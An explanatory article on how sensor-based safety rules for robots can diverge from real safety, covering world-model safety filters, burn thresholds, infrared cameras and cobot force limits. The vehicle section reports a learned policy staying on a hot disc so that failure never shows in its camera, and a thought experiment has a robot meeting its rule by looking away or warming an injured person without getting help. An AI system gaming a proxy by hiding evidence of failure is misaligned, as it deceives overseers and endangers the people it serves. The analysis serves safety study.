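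The colour-only filter usually stepped in early. Its safety value reached the threshold at an average brightness of 0.59, with a wide scatter. But in 85% of trials, its fallback action was to leave the pan where it was.

A separate test of the predictions suggests why. Kim and colleagues gave each model three moments of a recording and the actions that followed, and had it predict 16 steps ahead. Both models missed a violation in about 2% of cases. The colour-only model also predicted a violation in 15% of cases where none occurred, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one recording, the arm lifted the pan to safety, but the colour-only model predicted that this would overheat the wax. If lifting and staying both seem to lead to failure, choosing the action with the highest value does not favour lifting. As at Warsaw, the harm occurred because the system rejected the action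 that would have prevented it.

### Why accuracy hid the gap

To find out how much each camera revealed about safety, Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output and used its errors to estimate the mutual information between the image and the safety label. They divided this by the label's entropy to get the share of uncertainty about the label that the image removes.

| Camera | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
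|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% |

The colour camera's plain accuracy is only ten points lower than the infrared camera's, but plain accuracy can be high simply because most moments in such recordings are safe. About a tenth of the cases in the prediction test were violations, and on such data a classifier that always answered "safe" would be about 90% accurate without detecting anything. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on safe and unsafe moments, so the same classifier would score 50%.

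Kim and colleagues prefer mutual information because it separates the two cameras more sharply than either kind of accuracy. Its advantage over balanced accuracy comes from the scale. When balanced accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, the colour camera scores 0.25 and the infrared camera 0.97, a wider gap than mutual information gives. Either measure would have given a warning before anyone put the pan on the hotplate.

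The estimates are rough because they come from 40 wax recordings, only a tenth of which were used for the final evaluation. They are also lower bounds, because a simple classifier can miss information that is in the image. In a simulated version of the task, the two cameras together scored slightly lower than infrared alone (0.903 against 0.909), even though adding a camera can't remove information. The difference between 0.22 and 0.80 is far larger than this 0.006 gap.

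### The vehicle that stayed on the hot plate

The simulated version shows the failure more clearly because its designers controlled what each camera recorded. A small vehicle drives on a plane with a hot disc in the middle. It heats up on the disc and cools down off it, and the safety requirement is that its heat, on a scale from 0 to 1, never exceeds 0.8. In the infrared image, the vehicle gets brighter as it gets hotter. In the colour image, it looks the same at every temperature while it is on the disc. If it has overheated, it looks burnt in the colour image once it leaves the disc, and stays that way even after it cools.

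Kim and colleagues trained the world models on 4,000 random drives, then started the vehicle cool and at rest on the disc. With both cameras, the filter made the vehicle accelerate off the disc before it overheated, but with colour alone the filter kept it on the disc, where it overheated.

Heat is a latent variable for the colour camera, meaning that no available reading shows it directly. A vehicle at 0.3 and a vehicle at 0.9 look the same on the disc, so the failure classifier cannot tell them apart. A burnt vehicle can appear in the image only after it leaves the disc. A fallback trained to avoid low scores therefore does best by staying on the disc, because the camera then never records an image that would score low. The project page for the first version of the paper, *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, describes this as "avoiding seeing failure states rather than preventing failure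 itself".

This is a worse kind of false acceptance than a faulty thermometer passing a hot plate, because the thermometer's error doesn't influence what the robot does to the plate. Here the training selected, from the available actions, the one that kept the evidence out of sight. Maximising a score based on visible failure was enough to cause this, without anyone tampering with a camera or any component having a goal of concealment.

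The wax is a less extreme case, because part of it had often visibly melted by the time it reached the limit. The colour image therefore contained some evidence, though it came late.

### When the evidence arrives too late

Kim and colleagues call the problem with the wax an estimation gap, meaning that the observations do not show whether the robot is violating the requirement now. They contrast it with a prediction gap, in which a violation is clear once it happens but the robot cannot reliably foresee it.

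The paper's example of a prediction gap is a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle may be empty or full of rice, and the requirement is not to spill, defined as no more than five visible grains. A colour camera shows spilled rice clearly but can't show what is inside the bottle. A touch sensor on the robot's finger gives some indication of whether the bottle is full.

The colour camera passes the indistinguishability test from the previous section, which compares complete histories, because every spill appears in the picture. But to prevent a spill, the robot has to decide before it happens, so the test has to compare only the readings up to that decision. Until the rice starts to fall, a full bottle and an empty one look the same to the camera.

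The mutual-information score has the same limitation. The colour camera removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether a spill was in progress, and touch removed 22%. Adding touch to colour raised the score by less than one point. An engineer who chose sensors by this score would have left out touch, even though it greatly improved prediction. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with touch gave a probability that low to only one of the movements that caused a spill.

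### Infrared during training only

An infrared camera on every robot would be the obvious way to detect the wax's heat, but it costs money. Kim and colleagues tried using infrared only in training. Their modified model received only colour images as input, but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from its latent state. After training, they removed the infrared camera. *PIGDreamer* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots that learn by trial and error. Some components receive the full state of the world during training, and the deployed robot runs without those components.

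| Filter | Trials in which the arm lifted the pan | Average brightness when the filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 3 of 20 | 0.59 |
| Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.70 |
| Colour, with infrared in training | 20 of 20 | 0.52 |

The modified model lifted the pan every time, although its encoder's output contained no more information about the wax's temperature than before. Its mutual-information score was 0.15, slightly below that of the ordinary colour model. The model had become better at predicting the effects of actions. During training, the infrared images showed that a pan on the plate gets hotter and a lifted pan does not, whatever the temperature.

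The robot therefore learned how to respond but still couldn't tell when to do it. It stepped in at an average brightness of 0.52, well before the failure mark of 0.75, and its timing varied about three times as much as with a working infrared camera. A cook with this timing would often take the pan off the heat too early. Although the robot lifted every time, the variation was too large to show that it would lift in time by a known margin.

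The remedy also relied on the fact that lifting the pan is safe at every temperature. Even a robot that can't measure temperature therefore has a safe action available, as did the blind robot that never touched the lava. If the right action depended on the temperature, as when wax must be neither too hot nor too cold, training with infrared would probably help much less.

### Calibrated caution

For the rice, Kim and colleagues kept the world model and changed the threshold at which the robot stops pouring. They recorded 50 spills, noted the failure probability the model had predicted just before each one, and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest. If a new spill comes from the same conditions, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so it has a 6 in 51 chance (about 12%) of falling below the threshold and being missed. This technique, called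 conformal calibration, limits the rate of missed spills even when the model's probabilities are poor.

A poor model needs a very cautious threshold. With touch, the robot stopped any pour with a predicted spill probability of 24% or more, but with colour alone it had to stop at 2%. Kim and colleagues then ran 50 trials for each combination of bottle and sensors.

| Bottle | Sensors | Pours that went ahead | Pours stopped |
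|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Colour | 14% | 86% |
| Full | Colour and touch | 14% | 86% |
| Empty | Colour | 18% | 82% |
| Empty | Colour and touch | 60% | 40% |

Both versions let through about one spill in seven, close to the target. In the rows for the empty bottle, every stop is a false rejection, and the colour-only robot stopped empty bottles almost as often as full ones. Stopping 86% of pours at random, without using the camera, would have worked about as well. Calibration made the colour-only robot safer by making it stop nearly every pour. The robot with the touch sensor stopped the right bottles more often.

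*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) proposes a filter that compares the latent state the world model predicted with the one inferred from the next observation, and becomes more cautious during use as the difference grows. This should help when a model's mistakes show up in the images, but it would do little for the vehicle on the hot disc, where the predicted and real images match perfectly while the heat rises.

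### Missing from the image, or lost in the encoder

A low score for a camera can mean either that the image lacks the information or that the encoder discarded it. The encoder learns to keep information that helps with prediction or the robot's task. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two situations can be equivalent for these purposes but require different safe actions.

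Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied a case where the encoder was at fault. A simulated ball rolled through a maze with one block, plainly visible to the camera. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. They compared three encoders, calibrating each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

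| Encoder | Pairs the filter separated | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's own | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The same, with safety labels added to its training | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The world model's encoder had discarded information about the block, and adding safety labels to its training barely helped. A second, much smaller encoder, given the same images, kept that information. With that encoder, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter, although 6% of runs still ended against a wall, compared with 1% or fewer with the other two.

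The column for block collisions shows that calibration can guarantee a low average rate of misses while the rate stays high for a hazard the robot doesn't perceive. All three filters met the 2% target for dangerous actions overall, because most of those actions involved walls, whose danger a filter can work out from the ball's position and speed. But the filter that couldn't see the block accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of it.

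Mootz and colleagues also calculate how cautious a filter must be with a given encoder. They group recorded moments with similar latent states and similar actions, then count the safe moments that share a group with a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per group and accepts no recorded danger must refuse the actions in all of these safe moments. This safe-side rule, applied to the recordings, would refuse about 96% of safe actions with the world model's encoder and 45% with the separate one. The trained filters in the table refuse fewer because they can distinguish between moments in the same group and because they accept some danger.

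A better encoder can't recover information the camera never recorded. In the wax-melting experiment, training with infrared pushed the encoder to keep any trace of temperature in the colour image, but the mutual-information score did not rise. This suggests that the image rather than the encoder limited the score, though a simple classifier's score can't prove it.

### What the infrared label measured

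Even the infrared camera provided only a proxy for the requirement. The requirement concerned wax above 72 °C, but the label was based on average brightness. Kim and colleagues equate the 0.75 mark with an average of 70 °C, but it would correspond to 72 °C if brightness rose evenly across the camera's stated range of 57 to 77 °C.

The averaging matters more than those two degrees. If half of the visible wax is at 62 °C and the other half is at 77 °C, the average is 69.5 °C and the label is "safe", even though half of the wax is five degrees over the limit. The camera also measures only the surface, and a hotplate heats from below, so the wax underneath may be hotter. A filter trained on these labels could match them perfectly and still let some of the wax overheat. Whether wax at 72 °C would burn anyone depends on the skin and the time of contact, which neither camera recorded.

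## Temperature readings as measures of burns and of living people

That experiment could not show when heat injures a person, because nobody touched the wax. Moritz and Henriques (1947), in *Studies of Thermal Injury*, measured how temperature and time of contact combine to burn skin. They held hot liquid against the skin of pigs, which resembles human skin, and later against the skin of people, for a few seconds to several hours. The lowest temperature that damaged skin was about 44 °C, and it took around six hours.

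### Adding up heat over time

Henriques summarised the results in a formula borrowed from chemistry, the damage integral:

Ω = ∫ A exp(−E/RT) dt

T is the skin's temperature in kelvin, R is the gas constant, and A and E are constants that researchers fit to experiments. In *Assessing skin thermal injury risk in exposure tests of heating until flight*, Wang, Foley and Zhou (2024) use A = 8.82 × 10⁹⁴ per second and E = 603,000 joules per mole. They class a total from 0.53 to 1 as a first-degree burn, from 1 to 10,000 as second-degree, and anything higher as third-degree.

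At a constant temperature, the integral is the rate multiplied by the time. With these constants, it grows by 0.091 per second for skin at 55 °C and by 0.00036 per second for skin at 47 °C. Two seconds at 55 °C therefore add up to 0.18, well short of a burn, while an hour at 47 °C adds up to 1.3, a second-degree burn.

A machine that follows the rule "the skin never exceeds 50 °C" would reject the harmless touch above 50 °C but accept the hour at 47 °C that causes a burn. In signal temporal logic, that hour satisfies the "always" rule with a robustness of 3 °C throughout. The margin doesn't prevent the burn, because the damage builds up over the hour.

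The damage rate roughly doubles with each extra degree, so Yen, Colella and colleagues (2020), in *Contact Burn Injuries Part I*, convert every exposure into equivalent minutes at 43 °C. They double the count for each degree above that and place the burn threshold at 600 equivalent minutes. The hour at 47 °C counts as 60 × 2⁴ = 960 equivalent minutes, and the two seconds at 55 °C count as about 137.

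The formula works better for long exposures than for short ones. The next table compares the times the formula gives for reaching Ω = 1 with Moritz and Henriques' times for second-degree burns from hot water, as *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital* reports them.

| Temperature | Time from the formula | Time from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 49 °C | 11 minutes | 9 minutes |
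| 55 °C | 11 seconds | 20 to 30 seconds (deep burn) |
| 60 °C | 0.4 seconds | 3 seconds |

*Damage integral and other predictive formulas for nonisothermal heating during laser exposure* (Ahmed, Noojin and Denton, 2022) explains the mismatch. The layer of cells at the base of the epidermis, whose death marks a second-degree burn, took about 20 seconds to reach the temperature of the surface. Assuming that these cells are at the water's temperature from the first instant therefore overestimates the damage. Using their true, rising temperature underestimates it, because researchers fitted the constants to steady heat. In tests where laser exposures of a twentieth of a second were just enough to kill retinal cells, the usual method gave about 0.07 instead of 1.

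The integral also has no term for healing, so taken literally it predicts that skin at a normal 37 °C would burn in about 48 days. Modellers avoid this by starting the count at a temperature such as 43 °C, so even a rule that adds up exposure needs someone to choose a cut-off.

### One reading, different burns

A robot seldom knows the temperature of the skin. It knows the temperature of the object, and the link between the two depends on what the object is made of. When two thick bodies touch, the surface between them quickly settles at a weighted average of their temperatures. Each body's weight is the square root of its thermal inertia, the product of its conductivity, density and heat capacity. With the values in CENELEC's *Temperatures of hot surfaces likely to be touched* (2007), a guide from the European electrical standards body, skin at 33 °C that touches steel at 70 °C goes to about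 66 °C. Skin that touches wood at 70 °C goes to about 42 °C. (CENELEC warns that calculations of this kind put the burn threshold too high for very poor conductors, so wood is somewhat less forgiving than it looks here.)

Thickness matters too, because a thin object cools as it heats the hand. Yen and colleagues, engineers at the consultancy Exponent and at Facebook, modelled four objects, all starting at 80 °C.

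| Object | Time to a burn |
|---|---|
| Aluminium, 5 mm thick | Almost none |
| Aluminium, 1 mm thick | About 1 second |
| Plastic, 5 mm thick | About 70 seconds |
| Plastic, 1 mm thick | Never |

People's skin also varies in thickness, which affects how badly the same spill burns them. *Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing* (Log, 2017) simulated water at 85 °C soaking into cotton on a thigh. The damage integral reached 1.21 with an epidermis 40 micrometres thick, but only 0.54, barely a first-degree burn, at 80 micrometres. Removing the wet cloth after two and a half seconds halved the damage in the standard case.

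The histories in each pair have the same reading but different outcomes, so an object's temperature cannot determine whether the requirement "no one is burned" is met. A rule can still err on the safe side if its limit is low enough for the worst material, the longest contact and the thinnest skin. That limit is about 43 °C, which would rule out serving hot food on a warm plate.

### What touch standards assume about people

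The main international standard for touching hot objects, ISO 13732-1, takes a middle course. It appeared as ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2006), and ISO confirmed it in 2022. CENELEC's guide builds on its data and gives these burn thresholds for long contacts:

| Material | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 8 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 51 °C | 48 °C | 43 °C |
| Ceramics, glass and stone | 56 °C | 48 °C | 43 °C |
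| Plastics and wood | 60 °C | 48 °C | 43 °C |

According to this table, the kitchen robot's 72 °C limit is much too high for a ceramic plate that someone will carry. The robot could measure temperature perfectly and always obey the limit, yet still burn most of the people it serves.

The thresholds refer to the object's temperature because, as CENELEC explains, there is no simple, practical way to measure skin temperature during contact. To relate the two temperatures, the researcher Siekmann used a thermesthesiometer, an instrument that heats up as a finger would. Siekmann pressed it against different materials and raised their temperature until the instrument showed the value at which Moritz and Henriques had found injury. Ungar and Stroud, engineers at NASA, criticise earlier spacecraft standards for setting a single object temperature for all materials. NASA's newer standards derive a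 safe temperature for each object from the skin temperature at which pain begins.

To use the thresholds, a designer has to choose a contact time. CENELEC recommends half a second to one second for adults, one to four seconds for elderly people, four seconds for children from two to five, and 15 seconds for children under two, whose reflexes are too slow. All the figures except the last rest on the domain assumption that a person who touches something hot will feel it and pull away.

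The assumption is false for someone who is unconscious, who has fallen and can't get up, or whose nerves no longer carry pain, as can happen with diabetes or a spinal injury. For people with physical disabilities, CENELEC's table gives no number, only "According to nature of disability". The text sets a minimum of one second and leaves the rest to the committee that writes the product standard. A metal heater at 50 °C is within the one-minute threshold. If a person with no feeling in one leg rests it on the heater for ten minutes and the skin reaches 50 °C, the damage integral is about 1.8.

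Even healthy people may feel no pain before gentle heat burns them. NASA's *Physiological Effects of Touch Temperature* (2023) lists experiments in which pain began at skin temperatures between 43 and 46 °C. But Moritz and Henriques found that prolonged heat first stung at 47.5 to 48.5 °C, according to the *Standard Guide for Heated System Surface Conditions that Produce Contact Burn Injuries* (2020) from ASTM, an American standards body. If the higher figures are right for slow heating, an hour at 47 °C could cause a second-degree burn without hurting.

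ASTM's guide also sets a weaker requirement than "no one is burned". It recommends conditions under which the average person gets at most a first-degree burn, after five seconds of contact in industry or 60 seconds of contact with a consumer product. CENELEC's thresholds don't apply to contact with more than a tenth of the skin, or with parts of the face near the airways, where injuries can be severe even at 43 °C.

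### What an infrared camera measures

A robot that can't touch everything with a thermometer will probably use an infrared camera. All objects emit infrared radiation, and hotter ones emit more, so the camera can calculate a surface's temperature from the radiation it receives. The calculation requires the surface's emissivity, which is the fraction of the maximum possible radiation that the surface emits at its temperature. Skin has an emissivity of about 0.98, so a camera measures its surface temperature well. It can't measure the temperature of the tissue underneath, or of skin that is pressed against a hot object and hidden from view.

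Polished metal may have an emissivity of 0.1 or less, so it radiates little and mostly reflects radiation from the room. With an emissivity of 0.1, a polished pan at 100 °C in a 20 °C room emits 10% of the radiation that a perfect emitter at 100 °C would, and reflects 90% of the room's radiation that reaches it. Total radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a thermal camera set for an ordinary surface would report about 31 °C, roughly the temperature of a hand.

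This error is worst for bare metal, which burns skin faster than any other common material and is also the most likely to look cool to an infrared camera. An engineer can enter the correct emissivity, but the result then depends heavily on knowing what the metal reflects. Measuring a patch of matt paint or tape on the pan is more reliable, because the patch takes on the pan's temperature and radiates almost as much as a perfect emitter would.

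Most of these cameras work at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres, which ordinary window glass blocks. A camera pointed at an oven door therefore measures the temperature of the door, and one pointed at a closed car measures the temperature of the windows, not of the people inside.

### Heat as a sign that someone is there

Many machines use warmth to detect whether a person is present. The domain assumption is that people are warmer than whatever is behind them. Skin is usually about 33 °C, so a face stands out clearly in a room at 20 °C but gives no contrast in a room at 33 °C.

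Consider a sensor meant to detect a child left in a parked car. A closed car in the sun can pass 40 °C. As the cabin warms towards skin temperature, the child fades from the infrared image. The child also loses less and less heat to the air and the seats, until sweating is the only way left to cool down. The contrast in the image and the child's ability to shed heat disappear together because both depend on the same temperature difference. The reading is therefore weakest as the danger becomes acute. (Once the cabin is hotter than the child, the child reappears as a cool shape, which a detector that looks only for warm ones would miss.)

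Clothing hides body heat from a thermal camera in the cold. With typical values for heavy winter clothes and still air at 0 °C, a simple heat-flow calculation gives a temperature of about 6 °C for the outside of a coat worn over skin at 33 °C. In a wind, the coat's surface falls below 3 °C. Better insulation also brings the surface closer to the air temperature, which makes the person harder to see. The face remains bright if it is uncovered and turned towards the camera, but a person lying face down in the snow may show only the coat.

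The opposite mistake, detecting a person where there is none, could also be common, since dogs, radiators and sunlit walls are warm too. Whether it is harmless depends on what the machine does in response. A machine that stops for a dog loses a few seconds, but a rescue robot that counts a radiator as a survivor may stop searching.

### A thought experiment: keep everyone at body temperature

Consider a hypothetical household robot with the safety requirement "the people here are alive and well". Its designers express this as a sensor rule that every human shape in view must have a temperature between 36 and 38 °C. Assume the robot has a perfect instrument for reading the deep body temperature of anyone it sees, so that the camera's weaknesses don't matter.

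The robot can comply by facing a wall, because a requirement about every human shape in view is met when there are none. If training rewarded the robot for complying, it could learn to avoid looking at people who are ill, much as the simulated vehicle learned to stay on the hot disc.

The robot can also correct a person's temperature without treating the injury. Someone who is bleeding heavily gets cold, and a heat lamp can bring the reading back to 36 °C while the bleeding continues. An observer might approve, because cold blood clots poorly and keeping an injured person warm is part of good first aid. But the rule is then satisfied, and the robot has no reason to call an ambulance.

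Finally, the rule can hold for hours after a death. Claus Henssge, a German forensic pathologist, published a cooling formula in 1988 that investigators use to estimate the time of death. For an unclothed body of 70 kg in still air, with the room at temperature T₀ and t in hours, it gives:

T = T₀ + (37.2 − T₀)(1.25 e^(−0.0617t) − 0.25 e^(−0.308t))

| Hours after death, room at 20 °C | Deep body temperature |
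|---|---|
| 1 | 37.1 °C |
| 3 | 36.2 °C |
| 6 | 34.2 °C |
| 12 | 30.2 °C |

The subtracted term represents the initial plateau, when the core stays warm because the outer tissues have to cool first. The body would satisfy the robot's rule for a little over three hours. Bedding thick enough to double the effective body weight in the formula would extend this to nearly seven hours. A robot that controls the heating could keep the room at 37 °C, where the body would never cool below the limit. An ordinary infrared camera would detect the cooling sooner, because skin cools faster than the core, but it would also raise an alarm for living people with cold hands.

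Other sensors would close most of these gaps:

| Gap | Added sensor | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The robot looks away | Fixed cameras, and counters at the doors | A counter misses someone |
| A lamp warms an injured person | Monitors for pulse, blood pressure and oxygen | An injury leaves all three normal for a time |
| A body is still warm | Radar that detects breathing, or a pulse sensor | A ventilator keeps the chest moving |
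| The room is as warm as skin, or clothing hides the person | The same radar, which works through cloth | A pet is breathing in the room |
| A polished pan looks cool | A contact thermometer | Someone holds the pan for too long |

With all of these fitted, the robot could tell fairly reliably that everyone in the house is alive, but not that they are well. A person can have a normal pulse and temperature while in pain, slowly going hungry or locked in a room. Asking people how they are gives the robot another reading, which can also miss harm. The person with no feeling in one leg will say that everything is fine while that leg rests against the heater.

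## Force limits for robots that touch people

Most industrial robots can kill, so factories keep them behind fences. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is usually a lighter arm that shares a workbench with people, and sooner or later it will bump into one of them. The requirement that it not injure anyone therefore has to be expressed as a numerical limit. The standard for these robots bases its limits mainly on the point at which a touch begins to hurt, whereas standards for hot surfaces start from the temperature that injures skin.

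ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification better known as ISO/TS 15066, describes four ways for robots and people to share a space. In three of them the robot stops, keeps its distance or moves only under a person's guidance. The fourth, power and force limiting, lets a moving robot touch people as long as the contact stays within limits for the body part touched. The specification gives a pressure limit for each of 29 points, from the middle of the forehead to the calf, and a force limit for each of 12 larger regions. Under DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, a contact is acceptable only if it meets both limits.

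The limits also depend on whether the person can move away. In a clamping contact, which the standard calls quasi-static, the robot traps a body part against a table or another machine. In an impact, which it calls transient, the body part can recoil. The limit for a hand is 140 N when clamped, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and 280 N in an impact. The standard also doubles the limit in an impact for every other body part except the head, for which it allows no increase.

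### From a force to a speed

A robot can't know how hard it will hit someone until it does, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation. The robot and the body part are two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent the flesh. On contact the spring shortens until both masses move at the same speed. The force F is then at its peak, and the spring holds an energy of F²/2k. That energy came from the robot's motion towards the person and equals ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H. Equating the two gives the highest permissible speed:

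v = F / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and an effective mass of 0.6 kg for a hand. The standard counts the robot's mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an unloaded arm with 30 kg of moving parts counts as 15 kg. If the hand is free, the reduced mass μ is 0.58 kg and the speed limit is 280/208, or about 1.35 m/s. A hand trapped against a table can't recoil, so it acts as if its mass were infinite, and μ rises to 15 kg.

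| Hand | Force limit | Hand's mass in the formula | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Trapped, with the usual mass left in | 140 N | 0.6 kg | 0.67 m/s |
| Trapped | 140 N | Infinite | 0.13 m/s |

The middle row shows an easy mistake to make. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but does not change the masses, and they recommend the calculation in the last row.

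Before contact, the robot's own readings are the same whether the hand hangs in the air or lies on the table. A cautious rule therefore has to use 0.13 m/s wherever something could trap a hand, about a tenth of the 1.35 m/s allowed for a free hand. Cameras could tell the two situations apart, but according to Zanella and colleagues, most industrial installations don't use them this way. The speed in the formula is relative to the person, so if someone reaches towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot may move towards them at only 0.35 m/s.

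Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, checked the formula by driving two cobots down onto a force gauge as stiff as a hand 934 times. For one of them, a KUKA arm moving at 0.3 m/s, the formula predicts 260 N everywhere. The curve they fitted to their measurements gives about 420 N low down and near the robot's base, but only about 200 N high up and far out. Speeds set by the formula would therefore be dangerous low down near the base and needlessly slow high up and far out. The other arm, a UR10e, never clamped the gauge because its controller made it bounce back on contact.

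### Where the limits came from

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study, which DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) summarises. The researchers pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges, with steadily rising force, against 29 points on each of 100 volunteers. The volunteers pushed a button when the pressure became painful.

The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so three quarters of the volunteers reported pain at or below it. Contact at the limit would therefore hurt most people a little. A limit meant to keep contact painless would have been near the bottom of the range.

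The force limits refer to injury, while the table's other column refers to pain. DGUV's research institute reviewed 180 publications and chose forces at which any injury should stay below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which trauma researchers use. The doubling for impacts also came from the literature, where the reported factors were two or more. ISO said its values were likely to change in future editions.

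### Measuring pain again in Magdeburg

Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, set out to replace the estimates with measurements. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe the two machines it used. The clamping device was the one used in Mainz. An experimenter turned a hand crank to push a rod against the volunteer, who held a switch to make the rod spring back as soon as it hurt. For impacts, a weighted pendulum struck the volunteer at increasing speeds, up to 1.25 m/s, until they said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow.

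The Magdeburg team tested 112 people at 28 points. It proposed new limits, also at the third quartile, which for clamping compare with the existing ones as follows:

| Point | Force limit, ISO (N) | Force limit, Magdeburg (N) | Pressure limit, ISO (N/cm²) | Pressure limit, Magdeburg (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 40 | 110 | 40 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 80 | 120 | 50 |
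| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 140 | 50 |
| Palm | 140 | 150 | 260 | 60 |
| Thigh | 220 | 140 | 250 | 70 |

The force limits for the hand agree well with the newer values, but several limits for the trunk are nearly twice as high as the newer ones. Doubling the limits for impacts also allows too much force in some cases. For blunt contacts, the measured factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.7. For a blow to the abdomen, the team proposed a limit of 90 N, while ISO/TS 15066 allows 220 N.

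The gap between the pressure limits is harder to explain, because both groups used the same device. In a direct comparison, the Mainz pressures averaged nearly three times those of a Magdeburg control group. That group had only 11 people, but the pressures in a Korean study of men were much closer to Magdeburg's than to Mainz's. The Magdeburg team also noticed that the Mainz results for the abdomen combine a very high pressure, 335 N/cm², with a force of only 36 N, which is implausible for soft tissue that spreads a load. The Mainz pressures are probably too high for the softer parts of the body.

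Men tolerated more force than women at most points on the trunk, arms and legs, but there was no clear difference at the head and fingers. When a blunt object pressed on the breastbone, men's thresholds were nearly double women's. The team set its limits for a workforce that is 70% male. According to its statistical model, clamping at the proposed breastbone limit of 80 N would hurt over 90% of women and about 60% of men. The 70% figure is therefore another domain assumption, and it is false in any workshop that employs mostly women.

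### Pain without injury, and injury without pain

Pain usually comes well before damage. Earlier studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first hurts, and none of the Magdeburg volunteers was injured. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports similar results for 37 men struck by a pendulum on the upper arm and thigh until it hurt, with reddened skin in two cases and no bruises.

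This margin is the argument for using pain as a proxy for injury, though some researchers think it makes robots slower than they need to be. The existing force limits reduce the margin because they exceed the newer pain thresholds. In the table above they are at most about twice those thresholds, but for the shoulder joint ISO/TS 15066 allows 210 N, which is three and a half times the 60 N the Magdeburg team proposed and enough to bruise.

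At the neck, injury may come before pain. The Magdeburg physicians refused to allow tests on the neck muscle because pressure there could affect nerves that control vital functions, and a volunteer might faint and fall badly before pain gave any warning. The team instead estimated a clamping limit of 70 N from its results for the temple. ISO/TS 15066 allows 150 N on the neck, more than it allows on a hand.

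The 29 points don't include the eyes or the larynx. DGUV's guide rules out any contact with them and tells designers to keep the robot's path away from the head. A robot can check the position of its own arm, but the rule works only if the worker's head stays where the designer expected, which it may not when the worker leans over to see what has gone wrong.

A robot holding a sharp object can stay within the force limit and still exceed the pressure limit. The limits for the back of the dominant hand are 140 N and 200 N/cm², so the pressure limit is stricter for contact areas below 0.7 cm². If a screwdriver tip with an area of 0.1 cm² presses on the hand with 140 N, the pressure is seven times the limit, but the robot's force reading is the same as it would be with a padded gripper. Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, which makes cobots, said in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact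 with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016) that a force-limited robot that handles a knife still needs a guard.

The experiments also provide little evidence about repeated contact. Volunteers in the Magdeburg clamping tests rested for at least 45 seconds between loads, and nobody was hit on the forearm in the same way several hundred times a shift for months. A draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery* sorts contacts partly by how often they happen.

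A robot can injure someone without exceeding any contact limit, or even without touching them. A worker who flinches from an arm that moves unexpectedly may step back off a platform or fall against another machine, and no force reading would record the fall. DGUV's guide calls for slip-resistant floors and clear, predictable robot paths, and it requires that the robot not knock anyone over.

### What the test measures and what the robot reads

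To check an installation, an engineer fixes a measuring device where the robot might hit a person and lets the robot run into it at full working speed. The device contains a spring that matches the stiffness of the body part, such as 75 N/mm for a hand or 10 N/mm for the abdomen. A rubbery pad can stand in for soft tissue, and a film on top records the pressure. If the force is too high, the engineer lowers the robot's force or speed settings. If only the pressure is too high, the engineer usually adds padding or fits a rounder tool.

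The device is used only during the test. During operation, the robot monitors its speed, its position and the forces in its own joints. Some arms have torque sensors in each joint. Others estimate an outside force from the current their motors draw, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes. None of these readings shows the pressure on someone's skin or which part of the body the robot has touched.

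The sensor rule is therefore a set of limits on torque, speed and position. Relying on it to meet the force limits assumes that the robot will hit a person as it hit the test device, with the same tool, workpiece and path. A new program or a worn brake can make that assumption false without changing the robot's safety settings. DGUV's guide recommends yearly inspections and new measurements after such changes.

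### The 2025 revision and the risk assessment

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in February 2025. According to Zanella and colleagues, Annex M of its second part repeats the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* expects the next revision to take the Magdeburg results into account.

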